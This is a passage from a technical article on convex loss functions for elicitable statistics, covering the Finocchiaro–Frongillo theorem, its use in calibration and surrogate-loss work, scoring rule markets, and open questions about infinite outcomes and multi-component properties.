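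The paper's plots cover only reports from 0 to 1, but these expressions are positive over the whole range, including negative reports. The values below show how the weight corrects V(r, 2) without causing problems in the other two functions.

| r | λ(r) | V(r, 2) | λV(r, 1) | λV(r, 2) | λV(r, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.366 | 1.89 | 0 | −2.58 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
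| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.69 | −0.36 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.36 | 2.72 |

As r increases from 0.5 to 1, V(r, 2) falls from 0.75 to 0.50, while λV(r, 2) rises from 0.75 to 1.36. The resulting losses have no elementary formula, but gradient descent uses only their slopes, which are the functions λV.

In this example, Finocchiaro's thesis defines h as minus the derivative of log λ, which has the wrong sign. With h = 4r − 1, that definition would give the weight exp(r − 2r²), and λV(r, 2) would already be decreasing at r = 1/2.

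The even simpler choice h(r) = 2r also works here. The weight is then exp(r²), and the three derivatives are λ times 2r² − 2r + 1, (1 − r)(1 + 2r²) and 2r² + 1. All three are positive for every report below 1.

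## What the result gives to machine learning and markets, and where it stops

In machine learning, the theorem helps with direct elicitation, where the number a model outputs is the desired statistic itself. Much of the earlier work on convex losses concerned indirect elicitation, where a link function converts the model's output into the statistic.

Support vector machines, for example, typically minimise the hinge loss max(0, 1 − uy), where the label y is −1 or 1 and u is the score. If label 1 has probability 0.7, the expected loss for scores between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.4u, so the best score is 1. The best score is still 1 if the probability is 0.9. Its sign gives the most likely label, but not that label's probability.

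### How many numbers a model has to output

Indirect elicitation can recover the variance as well, but the model may have to output several numbers. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*, proved that a convex loss for the variance needs two. Two are enough because the loss

(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)²

is convex and elicits E[Y] and E[Y²], and the link r₂ − r₁² turns these into the variance.

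It is harder to show that one number is too few, because a property that is not elicitable, such as the variance, might still be a function of some other single statistic that has a convex loss. For example, when the outcomes are 0 and 1, the variance is m(1 − m), where m is the mean, so it is enough to elicit the mean with squared loss and compute the variance from it.

The proof uses a lemma about convex losses. If the report consists of d numbers, every distribution belongs to a set, defined by d linear equations, on which the same report is optimal. Take the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, where the distributions fill a triangle, and suppose one number were enough to determine the variance. The variance would then be constant along a straight segment that passes through the uniform distribution and runs from edge to edge of the triangle. Mixing two distributions with equal variances but different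 means gives a larger variance, so the mean would have to be constant along the segment too. The uniform distribution has mean 0, so the segment would contain every distribution with mean 0. But the variance of these distributions ranges from 0, when the outcome is certain to be 0, to 1, for a fair coin between −1 and 1.

Finocchiaro and colleagues state the result for continuous densities on the real line, and they remark that even this simple bound was new.

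The same lemma applies to classifiers that may abstain. With three labels, let the best answer be the most likely label if its probability is at least 1/2, and "abstain" otherwise. Abstaining is best at the uniform distribution, which is the centre of the triangle of possible distributions, but every line through that centre leaves the region where abstaining is best. A convex loss therefore requires predictions of at least two numbers, and an earlier construction uses exactly two. For the continuous statistics that the 2018 theorem covers, one number is always enough and no link is necessary.

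### What later work takes from the theorem

Derr and colleagues cite the theorem in their study of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated for a property if, for each value she forecasts, the outcomes in those cases have that value of the property. If it rains on 60% of the days when she forecasts 70%, her calibration error for that forecast is 0.1. Her swap regret is how much lower her average loss on those days would have been if she had replaced 70% with the best single alternative. If the loss is half the squared error, the best alternative is 60% and the swap regret is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

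They extend this relationship between calibration error and swap regret from the mean to any real-valued property with an oriented identification function V, using the integral of V as the loss. If the absolute value of V's expectation is always at most M times the distance between the report and the true value, a calibration error of α implies a swap regret of at most Mα²/2. If it is always at least N times that distance, a swap regret of β implies a calibration error of at most √(2β/N). For the mean, M and N are both 1.

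Derr and colleagues use the 2018 theorem only to defend the assumption that V is oriented. They write that, for finitely many outcomes, one can reweight any identification function so that it increases in the report, which makes it oriented. This claim is somewhat broader than what Finocchiaro and Frongillo proved. Their theorem starts from a V that is already oriented, which Lambert's result supplies, and multiplying V by a positive weight cannot change the sign of its expected value.

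Khurana and colleagues use the theorem even more loosely, naming it as one of four works that informed their study of surrogates with a single real-valued report. (A surrogate is a loss that stands in for one that is hard to minimise, such as the number of misclassified examples.) They use "calibration" in a different sense, which requires reports to lead to the right answer even when they only come close to minimising the expected loss.

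Hinge loss illustrates the difference. Suppose the link gives label 1 only to scores of at least 1. When label 1 has probability 0.7, the best score is 1, which gets the right label. But a score of 0.99 gets the wrong label, even though its expected loss of 0.604 is barely above the minimum of 0.6. Moving the threshold to 0 solves the problem.

Khurana and colleagues prove that a suitable link always exists if the surrogate is convex and differentiable, takes a single number, leads to the right answer at its exact minimum, and has a bounded, non-empty set of best reports for each outcome. If the surrogate has even one kink, a suitable link may not exist. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 1/4 and a wrong label has a loss of 1, so abstaining is best when both labels have probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. For all those probabilities, the surrogate (1 − uy)² + |u| is lowest at a score of exactly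 0. The link must therefore map 0 to "abstain" and every positive score, however small, to label 1. As a result, a model can get arbitrarily close to the minimum and still give the wrong answer.

Like the 2018 construction, their method builds surrogates by integrating an increasing function for each outcome. But it takes those functions from a 2020 paper by Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner on properties with finitely many values, so it does not depend on the 2018 theorem.

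### Betting on a statistic

A scoring rule market uses a loss to combine the opinions of many traders. The operator posts an initial report, and traders arrive one after another and may change it. A trader who moves the report from r₀ to r pays L(r, y) − L(r₀, y) once the outcome y is known, or receives money if this is negative. If money is no constraint, she does best to move the report to what she believes is the true value of the property. The losses of the intermediate reports cancel when the payments are summed, so the operator pays out only the loss of the first report minus the loss of the last.

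Hanson designed these markets for probability forecasts, and in 2008 Lambert, Pennock and Shoham extended them to any elicitable property. In practice, a trader may not be able to afford the whole move.

Convexity helps here. Suppose she goes only a fraction ε of the way, to r_ε = (1 − ε)r₀ + εr. For every outcome y, convexity gives

L(r_ε, y) − L(r₀, y) ≤ ε[L(r, y) − L(r₀, y)].

Her worst-case loss is therefore at most ε times that of the full move. Taking expectations and reversing the sign shows that her expected gain is at least ε times the expected gain from the full move.

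For example, suppose the loss is squared loss, the outcomes are 0 and 1, the current report is 0.5, and a trader believes the probability of outcome 1 is 0.8.

| Move | Loss if the outcome is 0 | Gain if the outcome is 1 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.53 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

A tenth of the move carries 8% of the risk and 19% of the expected gain.

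Frongillo and Waggoner (2018), in *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, call the requirement Bounded Trader Budget. A trader who disagrees with the current report must be able to make a trade with a positive expected gain, however small a positive limit she sets on her worst-case loss. Markets for the most likely outcome don't meet this requirement. If a correct guess pays $1, changing the guess always risks $1, so a trader with 50 cents cannot take part. Scaling the payments down would let her in, but then anyone could change the market's prediction for almost no money. Frongillo and Waggoner show that every market for a property with finitely many values fails the requirement, while markets for quantiles meet it if no single outcome has positive probability.

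The other requirement, Tractable Trading, comes from Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*. A trader must be able to efficiently compute the best trade within her budget, given her beliefs. In the example above, a trader who can afford to lose 0.1 can raise the report to about 0.592, where her expected gain is about 0.047.

Finocchiaro and Frongillo state, without giving a proof, that essentially every continuous, elicitable, real-valued property over finitely many outcomes has a market that meets both requirements. The argument about fractions of a move proves the claim for Bounded Trader Budget. (If the full move could bring an infinite loss, as with log loss, the trader can apply the argument to a target closer to the current report.)

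But the claim does not need convexity when the report is a single number. With a bounded, oriented V and λ = 1, the loss is continuous in the report, so a small enough move risks very little. The expected loss keeps falling as the report approaches the true value, so a small move in the right direction has a positive expected gain. The best trade is also easy to compute. For each outcome, the loss falls and then rises as the report increases, so the reports the trader can afford form an interval around the current one. She moves to the value she believes in, or as close to it as the interval allows.

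Convexity adds the guarantee that a fraction of a move risks at most that fraction of the full move's added loss. The logistic loss (σ(z) − y)², with outcomes y of 0 and 1, lacks this guarantee because it isn't convex. Moving the log-odds z from 2 to 6 risks an added loss of 0.219. Moving a tenth of the way, from 2 to 2.4, risks 0.065, or 30% of the full amount.

Convexity matters more when traders bet on a whole model. Abernethy and Frongillo wanted an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to reach a set accuracy and gave competitors a reason to keep their methods secret. In their mechanism, participants bet on changes to a shared model, and a later test set determines what each change was worth.

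For linear regression with squared loss, they require a deposit proportional to the distance between the old and new weights, which covers the most a participant could lose. The weights a participant can afford then form a ball around the current ones. Because the loss is convex in the weights, finding the best affordable change is a convex optimisation problem, even with many weights. A convex loss from the 2018 theorem could replace squared loss, letting participants fit a linear model of another statistic, provided the model's predictions stay within that statistic's range.

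A convex loss does not guarantee that traders can always cash out of a market. In a market for the mean with squared loss, they can. Suppose a trader moved the report from 0.5 to 0.8 and others have since raised it to 0.9. If she now moves it down to 0.6, her two trades together pay her 0.06 whatever the outcome. Frongillo and Waggoner call this trade neutralization and prove that, with finitely many outcomes, only markets for expectations and closely related properties allow it. A market for a ratio of expectations can offer a weaker version, in which a trader can always improve her worst case but may not be able to remove all her risk.

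### Infinitely many outcomes

One reviewer called the restriction to finitely many outcomes "very restrictive" and asked for either a proof for infinitely many outcomes under extra assumptions or a counterexample. The published paper has neither, but it identifies where the difficulty lies.

The ratio condition is proved for mixtures of two outcomes, but it also holds for mixtures of any two distributions with different values of the property, by the same calculation.

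Choosing a single weight that works for every outcome is the harder part. With finitely many outcomes, the growth rate h only has to fit between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. With infinitely many, there may be no highest or lowest limit, only a value that the limits approach. The limits could also grow without bound at a single report. The proof also requires the total number of kinks to be finite, but infinitely many functions can have infinitely many kinks in total.

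Continuity is also a problem for real-valued outcomes, where the median's usual identification function jumps from −1/2 to 1/2 as the report rises past the outcome. The median still has a convex loss, the absolute loss. Expectiles and ratios of expectations also keep their convex losses when there are infinitely many outcomes, provided the expectations exist, because their usual identification functions increase in the report for every outcome. The question remains open for general properties without such an identification function. In her 2022 thesis, Finocchiaro still listed this case as future work, and in 2025 Derr and colleagues cited the theorem only for finite outcome sets.

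### Strongly convex losses

A loss is strongly convex if its slope increases at or above some fixed positive rate, as it does for squared loss. Strong convexity makes fitting a model easier still, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Finocchiaro and Frongillo suggest that, roughly, a strongly convex loss should exist if the gap between the limits on h never shrinks to zero. They do not know which properties meet that condition.

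In their three-outcome example, the choice of h affects whether the loss is strongly convex. With h(r) = 4r − 1, the slope of the loss grows at a rate of at least 0.22 for every outcome and every report in the range, so the loss is strongly convex. With the simpler h(r) = 2r, the rate for outcome 2 falls to zero as r approaches 1, so the loss is convex but not strongly convex.

For some properties that the theorem covers, no choice of h works. One example is the cube root of the mean, with outcomes −1 and 1. The identification function V(r, y) = r³ − y increases in r, so its integral r⁴/4 − ry is a convex loss. But the derivative of r³ is zero at r = 0, so the derivative of λV there is λ′(0) for outcome −1 and −λ′(0) for outcome 1, which cannot both be positive.

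Strong convexity would also be useful for calibration. If the slope of the loss grows at a rate of at least N for every outcome, the expected value of V is at least N times the distance from the true value. Derr and colleagues need this condition to derive a small calibration error from low swap regret.

### Properties with several components

The theorem covers properties whose value is a single number. If a property has several components and each is elicitable with a convex loss, the sum of those losses is convex and elicits them all together. The loss for E[Y] and E[Y²] above is an example.

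The difficult properties are those that a loss can elicit only as a whole. The mean and the variance together are elicitable, because they determine E[Y] and E[Y²] and the other way round. Rewriting the earlier loss in terms of a reported mean r₁ and variance r₂ gives

(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ + r₁² − y²)².

This loss elicits the pair but is not convex. When the outcome is 2, the loss is 0 for the report (2, 0) and 16 for (−2, 0), but 20 for their midpoint, (0, 0).

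Finocchiaro and Frongillo wrote in 2018 that they had no characterisation of which vector-valued properties are elicitable, so they could not say whether all of those have convex losses. Not all do when outcomes are real-valued. Conditional value-at-risk and the corresponding quantile are elicitable as a pair, but Finocchiaro and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Fissler that no convex loss elicits them. That counterexample uses continuous distributions, so it does not settle the case of finitely many outcomes. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that a convex loss for conditional value-at-risk alone needs at least two numbers, and they conjecture that it needs at least three.
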